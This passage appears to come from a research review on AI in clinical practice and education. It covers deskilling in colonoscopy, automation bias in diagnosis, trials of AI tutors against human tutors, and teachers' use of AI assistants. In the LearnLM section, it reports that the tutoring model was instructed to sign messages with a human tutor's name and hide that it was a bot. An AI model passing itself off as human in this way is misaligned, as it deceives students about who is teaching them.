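Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. Before the software arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suspect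 that they had become less attentive when working without the software.

But more than the software changed between the two periods the study compares. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been more rushed. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which could happen if those rates had been high by chance.

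Another figure from the study fits both explanations. When the endoscopists used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still a lower rate than before the software arrived. Perhaps there were fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that endoscopists had become worse without AI, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors who had declined in this way. They later called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about the study.

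Newer evidence on deskilling is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Among inexperienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the margin of error for the experienced group is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%.

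The Norwegian researchers measured skill after endoscopists had stopped using AI, while the Polish endoscopists were still using it for some patients. Any loss of attention might therefore be temporary. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in detection without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called that result a "reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues point out that endoscopists may change over three years for other reasons.

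If deskilling occurs, it is especially serious for a doctor whose job is to supervise the AI, because she needs her own skills to recognise its mistakes. In the earlier worked example, the doctor alone scored 70%, the AI 85% and the two together 80.3%. Suppose the doctor's unaided score drops by six points, five in cases the AI gets right and one in cases it gets wrong. If she handles disagreements as before, the team's score falls by only about two points, to 78%, and she corrects the AI in 2% of cases instead of 2.5%. The hospital would see the full six-point loss only when the AI was unavailable.

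In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing some skills is harmless if doctors put the attention they save to good use. An endoscopist might spend less time searching each frame and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel. But hospitals would have to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. The letter recommends measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and having them practise regularly with the AI switched off. If AI improves detection, patients get worse care when doctors practise on them without it, so simulations seem preferable where they are realistic enough.

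### Which remedies work?

Training alone does not prevent automation bias. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial showed it even though all of them had been taught to evaluate LLMs critically. The training may still have reduced the bias, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

Explanations do not always stop clinicians from relying on wrong AI advice. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For example, a doctor can look up an abnormal blood result that an explanation points to, but a coloured patch on a scan only shows her where the software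 found something, and she still has to interpret the scan.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But they may then stick to their first answer even when the AI is right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis after doing their own did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it first.

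Showing clinicians how uncertain the AI is could in principle reduce both mistakes, if the uncertainty is lower when the AI is right. An LLM's own confidence scores may not be reliable enough for this. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave the same confidence score to patients from unfamiliar settings as to textbook cases.

A warning based on several models looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases using ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three LLMs of different families, shown with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than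 the physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the two cues together, so either could account for the gain. The overall score also doesn't show whether the physicians became better at recognising good advice or only more suspicious of bad advice. Errors that researchers plant may be easier for other LLMs to spot than natural mistakes, which several models may share. If the traffic lights do work on natural mistakes, the other LLMs will do much of the checking that hospitals now expect from doctors.

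## Can an AI tutor teach as well as a human tutor?

AI tutors have taught about as well as experienced human tutors in an hour of exam preparation with adult volunteers. Over a full term, university students whose courses included an AI tutor got lower grades than students without one. Few trials lasting months, or involving children, have compared human tutors with AI tutors working alone.

Human tutoring works, but many families can't afford it. England's government plans to trial AI tutors that could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged children a year (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). The government supported the plan with research showing that one-to-one tuition speeds up learning by about five months, but the tutors in those studies were human. The head of the Education Endowment Foundation, which produced the research, said the evidence on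 AI tutoring is "in its infancy".

### Better practice, worse exam

An AI tutor can raise a student's marks and still leave the student less able to work alone. Bastani and colleagues showed this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). About 1,000 Turkish high school students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, or with a version of GPT-4 whose guardrails drew on guidance from teachers and made it give hints instead of answers. Afterwards, everyone took an exam without AI.

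Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary version than without AI, and 127% higher with the guardrails. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI (for example, about 50 points instead of 60). Students who had used the version with guardrails did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought that both versions were helping. A student who is stuck on an equation normally has to choose something to try, notice that it failed and try something else. Asking GPT-4 for the answer skips these steps, so the student probably learns less. The guardrails seem to have prevented the harm, but they didn't measurably improve exam scores.

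Students also do this when no researcher gives them the AI. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review of 52 papers on AI in education, chosen because their methods could distinguish cause from coincidence. One, by Rismanchian and colleagues, used 3.2 million records from an American mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students began to spend less time on written problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. When they later answered questions under supervision, their odds of getting written problems right fell by about 25% relative to problems with graphs.

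### Two favourable trials

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a good class, using 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. In one week, half the students studied the topic at home with the AI tutor while the other half went to class, and the next week they swapped. Their median gain on a test was more than twice as large after the AI lesson as after the class, and most spent less time on the AI lesson than the class took.

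The class was a demanding comparison, because students solved problems in groups with instructors there to help instead of listening to a lecture. But the AI tutor also had a lot of help from the instructors, who had written solutions into its instructions for it to lead students through one step at a time. The trial covered only two lessons and tested students straight after each one. It also compared the AI with a class, in which nobody can go at their own pace, so it doesn't show how the AI would compare with an hour alone with a physics instructor.

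*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors in a study of 2,383 adults preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Each participant took a test in quantitative or verbal reasoning (a few did both), spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test with new questions and no help. The human tutors taught by video call, and all had either written GRE questions professionally or tutored for at least five years.

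Each section had 13 AI tutors, which were general-purpose LLMs with short instructions. They planned a lesson around the student's mistakes, wrote practice problems and taught by text chat. Nobody checked what they told the students, so the teaching was fully automated. Scores rose by 6.15 percentage points more with AI tutoring than with the videos, or about 1.7 more correct answers out of 27. Scores rose by 0.58 points less with AI tutoring than with human tutoring, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more.

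### How an equivalence test works

A trial that finds no significant difference between two tutors may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the tutors differ by a meaningful amount, and concludes that they are equally good only if there is strong evidence against that assumption.

The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then test whether the AI is worse than the human by more than the margin, and whether it is better by more than the margin. If they can rule out both at the 5% level, they call the two equivalent. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, since that interval leaves out 5% at each end. In StudentBench the margin was 0.25 SD, or 4.09 points, in either direction, and the interval fits inside it.

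That margin is generous. With enough participants, an AI tutor that added 6 points could count as equivalent to a human tutor who added nearly 10. The interval is more informative. If the true difference were at its lower end, human tutoring would add about 8.3 points and AI tutoring 6.15, so students with AI tutors would gain about a quarter less.

The comparison also depends on few human tutors, who taught only 140 of the 2,469 sessions. Each section had nine tutors, and some saw only one student. A rough calculation that treats every session as independent gives a somewhat wider interval, from about 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. That interval is still within the margin, but nine tutors may not be typical of the profession.

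Equivalence held for the quantitative section on its own but not for the verbal section, where the data couldn't rule out a difference larger than the margin. This doesn't prove that people teach verbal reasoning better, but students with human tutors gained more on average than students with AI in all three parts of the verbal section, so people may well have an advantage there.

### Who took part in StudentBench

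The company Handshake AI ran and funded the study. It recruited volunteers through its own platform. Each had to stay for the full hour and received $50 for completing a session. Most were between 18 and 24. The researchers dropped 186 AI sessions in which the student hardly used the tutor, for example by sending fewer than three messages.

Dropping those sessions makes sense if the aim is to measure how well AI tutors teach the students who use them. But a school also has to count the students who ignore the tutor, and a person on a video call is harder to ignore than an AI tutor.

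Watching unrelated videos is also a weak comparison for tutoring. No group spent the hour working through GRE problems alone, so some of the gain from AI tutoring may have come from practice.

Still, AI tutoring was cheap. The cheapest tutor, based on Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents a session, while the researchers put the price of a human tutor at $75 an hour. The Gemma tutor also passed a test of equivalence with the human tutors, but the researchers tested each AI tutor separately without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two may have passed by luck. For a student who would otherwise have no tutor, it matters little whether a human would have been slightly better.

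### A term with an AI tutor

The University of Maryland developed an AI assistant and had it tested before offering it to all 40,000 students. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 30 professors in subjects from English to biology took part in the autumn of 2025. The researchers randomly chose 15 to add the assistant to their courses, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it.

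In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) followed 2,379 students and found that final grades were 0.37 SD lower in classes with an AI tutor than in classes taking the same course without one. That difference is roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the class to below 64% of it. Students with access to the tutor were also much less active on the university's online learning platform, by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to go to college.

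Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor replaced other learning activities. A student who can ask it to explain the week's topic may not open the reading or attempt the exercises. Students' grades fell along with their activity on the platform, which suggests that they weren't learning the same material from the tutor instead.

However, grades are a rougher measure than a common exam. Professors knew whether their class had the AI, may have graded differently, and may have counted participation towards the grade. The researchers also assigned professors, not individual students, to the conditions, so chance differences between the 30 professors matter more than one would expect from the number of students. But the result is hard to dismiss as wishful thinking, since the university built the tool and its provost is one of the paper's authors.

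The classes without the AI tutor didn't get a human tutor instead. The trial therefore shows that adding an AI tutor to a course can do harm, but not that a human tutor would have done better.

### Stress and effort

Students who find tutoring unpleasant may not come back, and a test at the end of one session can't measure that. Megan Ennion, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, studied students' effort, perseverance, resilience and willingness to take on hard problems, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025). Her trial randomly assigned 149 students aged 16 to 18 to work with a human tutor, Khan Academy's AI tutor Khanmigo Lite, or a search engine with its AI features turned off. The students worked for two 20-minute rounds on mathematics problems harder than any in their school exams. Both kinds of tutor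 were supposed to guide students without giving them the answers. News Anyway reports the results.

| | Human tutor | AI tutor | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt stressed afterwards | 5.8% | 19.2% | 32% |
| Average fall in perceived difficulty between rounds (on a scale of 1 to 5) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

By the second round, students with the AI said they were trying significantly harder than students with a human tutor. This may mean the AI was good at encouraging them to persist, or the human tutors made the problems feel easier. Students with a human tutor attempted the most problems overall. Attempts rose slightly more between rounds among students with the AI, but the difference was too small to mean much. The type of help did not affect whether students chose easier or harder problems afterwards.

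Ennion thinks the human tutors were better at noticing when a student was confused or frustrated. But a student can also feel calm because a tutor is doing too much of the thinking, so lower stress doesn't prove better teaching. Each group had about 50 students, so the stress percentages represent roughly 3, 10 and 16 people. All the students attended one college. They took part in a single session, so the trial can't show how much they would have remembered a month later.

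A separate Cambridge study, published on 1 December 2026, examined teaching quality. According to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, AI teaches mathematics quickly and mostly accurately, but less effectively than a human tutor working with one student. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. A tutor that knows the right answer may still not see why a student got it wrong. The study is a reason to be cautious about applying StudentBench's quantitative result to mathematics teaching in general.

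### What would students have done instead?

The 52 papers in the Stanford review also conflict. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the AI replaced.

In StudentBench, the AI tutor replaced an hour of irrelevant videos, so almost any teaching would have been an improvement, whereas in Maryland it was compared with a working university course. AI can also do worse than the methods it replaces, as in Barcaui's study of 85 Brazilian business students, which was included in the review. Students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for those who used traditional resources, and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. They may have learned less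 simply because they spent less time on the subject.

An AI tutor can also take up time students would have spent practising. Oreopoulos and colleagues added one to a mathematics platform used by 6,997 American students in grades 6 to 8. Its hints and explanations slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions. Overall, they did no better on a later test than students who used the platform without the tutor.

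Kreijkes and colleagues compared using a chatbot alongside note-taking with using it instead of note-taking. In their trial, 344 English students aged 14 and 15 studied two texts by taking notes, using a chatbot or doing both. Students who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who only used the chatbot. But the students preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more, so a school shouldn't judge an AI tutor by how much students say they learned from it.

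### Why motivation matters more over a term

Barshay describes a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend. In Arizona, 6,000 middle school students had access to a mathematics tutor called Goblins, which could talk to them through a cartoon version of their teacher. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. However, the more motivated students may have used Goblins more and would have done better anyway. Half of the students reached two problems a week, an unusually high share for such software, but only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week.

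*AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* reports that most children don't stay with AI tutors long enough to benefit. One boy looked at the AI reading tutor Amira and refused to start. The Stanford centre that studies tutoring says the programmes known to work depend on "a relationship that keeps students showing up and engaged".

Tutoring may work without a close relationship, though. Matthew Kraft, an economist at Brown University, told Education Week (2026) that lasting relationships with tutors can increase motivation, but that more structured software has had promising results without them in schools that organised its use well. A teacher who sets aside time for the software and checks that students are working may provide much of the motivation that a human tutor would.

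This helps explain why AI tutors look better in short trials. Adults who are paid to stay for an hour don't need a tutor to persuade them to come back. An hour is also too short for most students to get bored with a chatbot or come to depend on it. Over a term, students have many chances to skip the reading or ask for an answer instead of working it out.

But longer use doesn't always lead to worse results. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and they scored 0.258 SD higher than students who had ordinary lessons. Teachers set the objectives and led class discussions, while students worked with Gemini in pairs, so the study tested AI combined with a teacher rather than an AI tutor alone. A British trial of Google's LearnLM also combined AI with humans, as human tutors checked every message.

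Some studies have found that students still remember, three days to a week later, what they learned with AI. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether the gains last much longer. Most of the studies took place in universities, so their findings may not apply to children.

### Is it better to withhold the answer?

Bastani and colleagues' result suggests that an AI tutor should give hints without giving the answer. But in a later trial, Cao and colleagues had 199 American college students practise with feedback from GPT-5, and those who were immediately given the right answer and an explanation did better on the test afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints.

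Unlike ordinary GPT-4, the version with guardrails in Turkey withheld answers and used guidance from the students' teachers. The guidance may have mattered more than withholding answers. The students' aims may also explain the difference, since a student who wants to finish an exercise quickly will copy an answer, while one who wants to understand it may read the explanation. Neither trial tested these possibilities separately.

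In the study by Oreopoulos and colleagues, the AI tutor improved students' results on one of the questions they had practised, but only if the platform required them to get three questions right in a row before moving on. Even then, it didn't improve their results on the broader test.

How much a tutor gets students to practise may matter more than how well it plans a lesson. Some of the AI tutors in StudentBench matched the human tutors even though experts rated their lesson plans poorly. In the quantitative section, students sent more messages when the AI replied faster, students who sent more messages solved more practice problems correctly, and those who solved more gained more on the test. These are only correlations, and Northcutt and colleagues didn't find them in the verbal section. But a slow tutor leaves students waiting, and the slowest one in the study took about half a minute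 to reply.

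## What does a human tutor add to an AI tutor?

Children use an AI tutor more when a person works alongside them. It is less clear whether a person improves the teaching itself, because none of the main trials where tutors approved an AI's messages or took its advice included a group of students taught by the AI alone.

### The AI drafts and a tutor approves

The British company Eedi runs a mathematics platform that schools use in lessons. Each of its multiple-choice questions has three wrong answers, each corresponding to a particular misconception. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) used the platform to test LearnLM, a version of Gemini trained for teaching.

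When a student answered a question wrongly, the platform opened a chat. LearnLM received the question, the wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. It drafted a short message, usually a question that might help the student find the mistake. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced the draft before the student saw anything. After the chat, the student tried the question again.

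The trial ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to tutoring. Each time a student in the tutoring group made a mistake, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a tutor's approval. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs.

| | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor's approval |
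|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring were far better than hints at getting students to correct a mistake. On a question from the next topic, students did 5.5 points better after a session with LearnLM than after one with a tutor alone (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4), and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM's sessions were better. Students answered that question on the same day, so the result is weak evidence about what they would remember in an exam.

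In the Mr Barton Maths podcast's *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind*, Bibi Groot of Eedi, who helped lead the study, suggests that the difference arose because LearnLM kept asking questions, while tutors who were short of time tended to find the mistake and fix it themselves. Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) reports that students also had longer conversations when LearnLM wrote the drafts. They may therefore have benefited simply from spending more time on the problem.

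### What the tutors changed

The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. A typical conversation had about eight drafts, so tutors changed about two in each.

Tutors adjusted the pace in 44% of their changes, typically by letting a student who had found the answer move on without explaining it. They made a message clearer or more accurate in another 34% and changed its tone in 20%. One tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, but LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions.

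Changing the pace could help or harm learning. Tutors said students got frustrated with LearnLM's questions and lost interest, and a student who has stopped trying won't learn much. But if Groot is right that the persistent questions made students think, tutors who cut the questions short may have removed part of what made LearnLM effective.

The trial can't show what the tutors' approval added, because no group received LearnLM's messages unchecked. Stanford researchers write in the SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* that the results suggest AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". That may be true, but the trial only tested LearnLM with tutors checking its messages.

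The approval rate can't replace the missing group. Tutors may have changed some drafts that would have worked just as well unchanged, and approved others that contained mistakes. The LearnLM Team and Eedi report only five drafts with errors. One asked about three numbers when there were two, and another included a word in Chinese characters. But tutors looked for errors only among the drafts they had changed, so the count leaves out any errors in the drafts they approved. Doctors often accept wrong advice, so tutors probably missed some errors too.

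Students also couldn't tell when an AI was writing. The researchers had told them that tutors might use AI, but the chat looked the same either way, and LearnLM had instructions to use a tutor's name and not reveal that it was a bot. If students try harder for a human tutor, that effect also helped LearnLM, and it may not help an AI tutor that students know is an AI.

### Eedi's second trial

In spring 2026, Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 students at ten British schools, a 12-week run and four groups:

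- Students in the first group get videos and practice questions after a mistake.
- The second group chats with an AI tutor that knows the question and the likely misconception.
- The third group's AI tutor also has information about the student, such as past results and earlier misconceptions.
- The fourth group chats with a human tutor who has no AI.

The design of *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) fixes two weaknesses of the first trial. Each student stays in one group throughout, so the effects of the tutoring can build up. The main outcome is a standardised mathematics test from another company, which students take before and after the trial.

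The trial should also test a claim about the first one. Groot told the education news site The 74 that LearnLM did well because it had very detailed information about each student's previous 20 weeks. But in the example the researchers published, LearnLM's instructions give only the student's first name, year group and a couple of scores, besides the question and the misconception. Comparing the two AI groups will show how much a fuller record helps, unless the effect is tiny. With the 1,200 students originally planned, the trial had a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between those groups and a 99% chance of detecting 0.2 SD.

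Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published any by early December. Groot expected the human tutors and the simpler AI tutor to do about equally well, and hoped that the better-informed AI would beat both. A human tutor again checks every message in both AI groups, so the results won't show whether the checking helps.

### The AI advises the tutor

An AI can also coach the human tutor. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested this with FEV Tutor, an American company whose tutors taught mathematics by text chat. A tutor who was unsure how to respond to a student's mistake could press a button. The system then sent the recent messages, with names removed, to an LLM, along with instructions based on how experienced teachers had reasoned aloud about similar mistakes. It showed the tutor three possible replies. The tutor could edit them, ask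 for new ones or choose a different strategy, such as setting a similar problem or simplifying the question. The student saw only what the tutor decided to send.

The researchers report 783 tutors and 1,013 students, but they started with more. They randomly divided 900 tutors into two equal groups. Of these, 872 answered a survey before the launch, and 783 taught at least one student from the school district in the study (388 with Tutor CoPilot and 395 without). The district had identified 1,534 eligible students, all behind in mathematics, and 1,013 attended at least one session with a tutor in the study. Both groups lost similar numbers of tutors, so the losses probably didn't distort the comparison much.

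At the end of a session, students could take a short test, which they had to pass before starting the next topic. They passed in 66% of the sessions whose tutors had Tutor CoPilot and 62% of the others. Tutor CoPilot raised the pass rate from 56% to 65% for students of the lowest-rated tutors. It made little difference for students of the highest-rated tutors, whose pass rate was already about 65% without it.

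Tutors didn't use the tool much. Wang and colleagues estimate that the pass rate rose by 14 points in sessions where the tutor used it. The average gain was 4 points, so if the tool made no difference in the other sessions, tutors used it in fewer than a third of all sessions. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 were similarly slow to ask it for advice.

Tutors with Tutor CoPilot asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave less generic praise. In interviews, some tutors said that its suggestions were "too smart" for the children, who were in grades 3 to 6, and that they had to simplify them. So the tutors contributed something, but the trial can't show how much, because no students received the suggestions directly. Earlier research by the same group found that LLMs tend to repeat the same few strategies unless an experienced teacher chooses the strategy for them.

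The gain in short tests may lead to little improvement over a full year. The researchers had planned to judge Tutor CoPilot by an end-of-year mathematics test, but they found no significant improvement on it. The study lasted only seven weeks, and students often switched tutors between sessions, so most had some tutors with the tool and some without. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year with the tool might raise scores by 0.024 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to above about 51% of classmates.

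### The AI teaches and a person keeps the child working

A human tutor can also leave the teaching to the AI and look after the student's motivation. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues tested this in *Access is Not Enough* (2026) with an AI tutor that teaches young children to read. In two American school districts, they randomly assigned children to use it alone or in a group of two to five with a human tutor.

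In the first district, the 174 children were in grades 1 to 5, and the tutors were staff at after-school programmes. In the second, the 181 children were in grades 1 to 3, and the tutors were middle school students who did well in English. The tutors talked with the children for about ten minutes, encouraged them and fixed technical problems while the children used the AI for 15 minutes, then spent a few minutes looking back on the session. They didn't teach reading. Children without a tutor were supposed to use the AI for the full 30 minutes, at least twice a week.

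Among the children without a tutor, 39% in the first district and 47% in the second never opened the platform, although the interventions lasted 14 to 31 weeks. Average use among all the children without a tutor was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. The company behind the platform says children need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit. Those who used it tended to be better readers already and were less likely to receive special education.

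Children with a human tutor used the AI more, even though the tutors took up half of each session. They read 71% more stories in the first district and 80% more in the second. The starting point was so low that the gain in the first district amounted to one extra story every five weeks. Over the whole study, a tutor added about 22 minutes of use in the first district and 98 minutes in the second. Reading scores did not improve in either district.

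So little extra practice could hardly have improved anyone's reading, however good the AI was. The tutors also didn't make children more likely to open the platform. If the children had been refusing to use it, a tutor would probably have persuaded some of them, so perhaps many of the planned sessions never took place. The tutors' effect varied widely between sites, which also suggests that much depended on how each school or programme organised the time.

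### Which students need a person most?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have reported larger benefits from hybrid tutoring, in which students practise with software while human tutors watch their progress and step in. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, studied 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at one American school. In the autumn, the students worked only with IXL, a program that chooses mathematics exercises to suit each student. In the spring, university students joined them by video call twice a week.

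A tutor's role depended on the student's score on the previous year's state test. Tutors for students who scored below the middle of their grade looked after about four students each and visited them in turn, spending around seven and a half minutes with each student per session. Tutors for students above the middle looked after about ten each, and those students had to ask for help.

The researchers focused mainly on the 287 students near the dividing line, because the two groups were most alike there. With human tutors, these students spent 25% more time practising and became proficient in 36% more skills. Their rate of improvement on a standardised test rose from about 1.3 to about 1.9 times the normal rate for their grades.

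But no students continued with IXL alone in the spring, so the comparison is between two parts of the year, and other things at the school may have changed. The improvement was also uneven. Between the winter and spring tests, average scores rose by 13 points in grade 5, where the norm is 4, but by only 3 in grades 6 and 7, where the norms are 4 and 3. Across all the students, the rise in the rate of improvement was smaller and could be due to chance.

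The students whose tutors came to them improved more on the standardised test than those who had to ask. The difference was larger for students far below the middle, though the evidence for this is weak. It fits an earlier study that Gurung and colleagues summarise, in which adding human tutors to the software didn't raise state test scores on average, but students one standard deviation below the average gained 0.15 SD. Weaker students also used the software less when left alone with it, as in the reading trials. If a school has few tutors, it should probably send them to the students least likely to ask.

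### How far does one tutor's time go?

The designs differ greatly in how much human time they need.

| Design | Students per tutor at one time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, tutor approves (LearnLM) | 3.5, compared with 2.3 for a tutor alone | £0.86 per chat, compared with £1.00 |
| AI advises the tutor (Tutor CoPilot) | No change reported | About $20 per tutor per year, on top of wages |
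| AI teaches, person encourages (reading trials) | 2 to 5 | Not reported |
| AI teaches, tutor visits each student (Carnegie Mellon) | About 4 | Not reported |
| AI teaches, tutor helps on request (Carnegie Mellon) | About 10 | Not reported |

The figures for LearnLM come from a small simulation after the trial, in which six tutors handled chats with six colleagues playing students. When LearnLM wrote the drafts, tutors could manage more chats at once, but each chat took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so they completed only about 16% more chats per hour.

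The AI cost less than half a penny per chat. The rest of the 86 pence was the tutor's pay, at £35.29 an hour, the average British rate for online tutors. As long as a person must approve every message, a cheaper AI will make almost no difference to the price. Sending the messages unchecked would cut the cost by over 99%, so a lot of money depends on whether the checking improves learning.

Tutor CoPilot makes a tutor's time more productive at low cost, but it doesn't save the tutor any time. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* reports that the LLM cost $1,419.66 for all 388 tutors during the trial. Traditional coaching costs at least $4,800 a year per teacher, although nobody has shown that Tutor CoPilot and coaching are equally effective. FEV Tutor adopted the tool for all its sessions but had closed by January 2025. Eedi and other companies have since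 adapted the idea.

Costs fall faster when the tutor doesn't have to handle every message. At the pay rate in Eedi's estimate, half an hour of a tutor's time would cost about £4.40 per student if four students shared it and £1.76 if ten did. Carnegie Mellon's university-student tutors would presumably cost less. Schools can also alternate between human tutoring and software. Gurung and colleagues describe a year-long randomized trial by Bhatt and colleagues in which each tutor had four students and taught two of them each day while the other two used software. This cost 30% less than having a tutor every day. Students gained 0.23 SD over those with no tutoring, compared with 0.26 SD in an earlier trial of daily human tutoring. The two trials had different students, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that software can replace much of a tutor's time with little loss in learning.

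*Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes a registered trial of Eedi's platform, planned for the 2026–27 school year with about 15,000 students at 28 British schools. The AI tutor starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins only when a student asks for help, so even the students who most need a person have to ask for one. The trial compares year groups that have the platform with year groups that continue as usual, so it won't separate the human tutors' contribution from the AI's.

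## What happens when teachers give their own work to AI?

AI can save teachers time on planning and help them give more feedback, but students don't always benefit. When researchers gave Turkish schoolteachers an AI assistant, their students became less motivated, and students of the weaker teachers also did worse in exams.

*Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, reports that 53% of American teachers of English, mathematics and science said they used AI in instructional tasks in a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND. A teacher who hands out AI-written notes is still in charge of the lesson, but if she hasn't thought about what is in them, the AI has done that part of her job alone.

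### The Turkish trial

Sungu, Lira and Duckworth (2026), in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, report a randomized trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12 at a chain of private schools. For ten weeks in spring 2025, some teachers had an assistant based on GPT-4o and customized to Turkey's national curriculum, while the others taught as usual. The assistant could help with planning, assessment, feedback and adapting lessons to different students. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, notes that about two-thirds of the conversations were requests for finished materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, and that the median conversation contained two prompts.

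Students whose teachers had the AI assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 SD lower, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. Exam results didn't change on average, but among students of lower-performing teachers they fell by 0.129 SD, and confidence fell by 0.183 SD.

An outside body set and ran the exams, so the drop can't be due to stricter marking by those teachers. But the researchers identified lower-performing teachers by their students' earlier marks, so a good teacher with a struggling class could have been placed in that group. The harm may therefore depend on the students as much as on the teacher. Many students also scored near the top of the exam, which could have hidden a small loss of learning among students of the stronger teachers, although their confidence didn't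 fall either.

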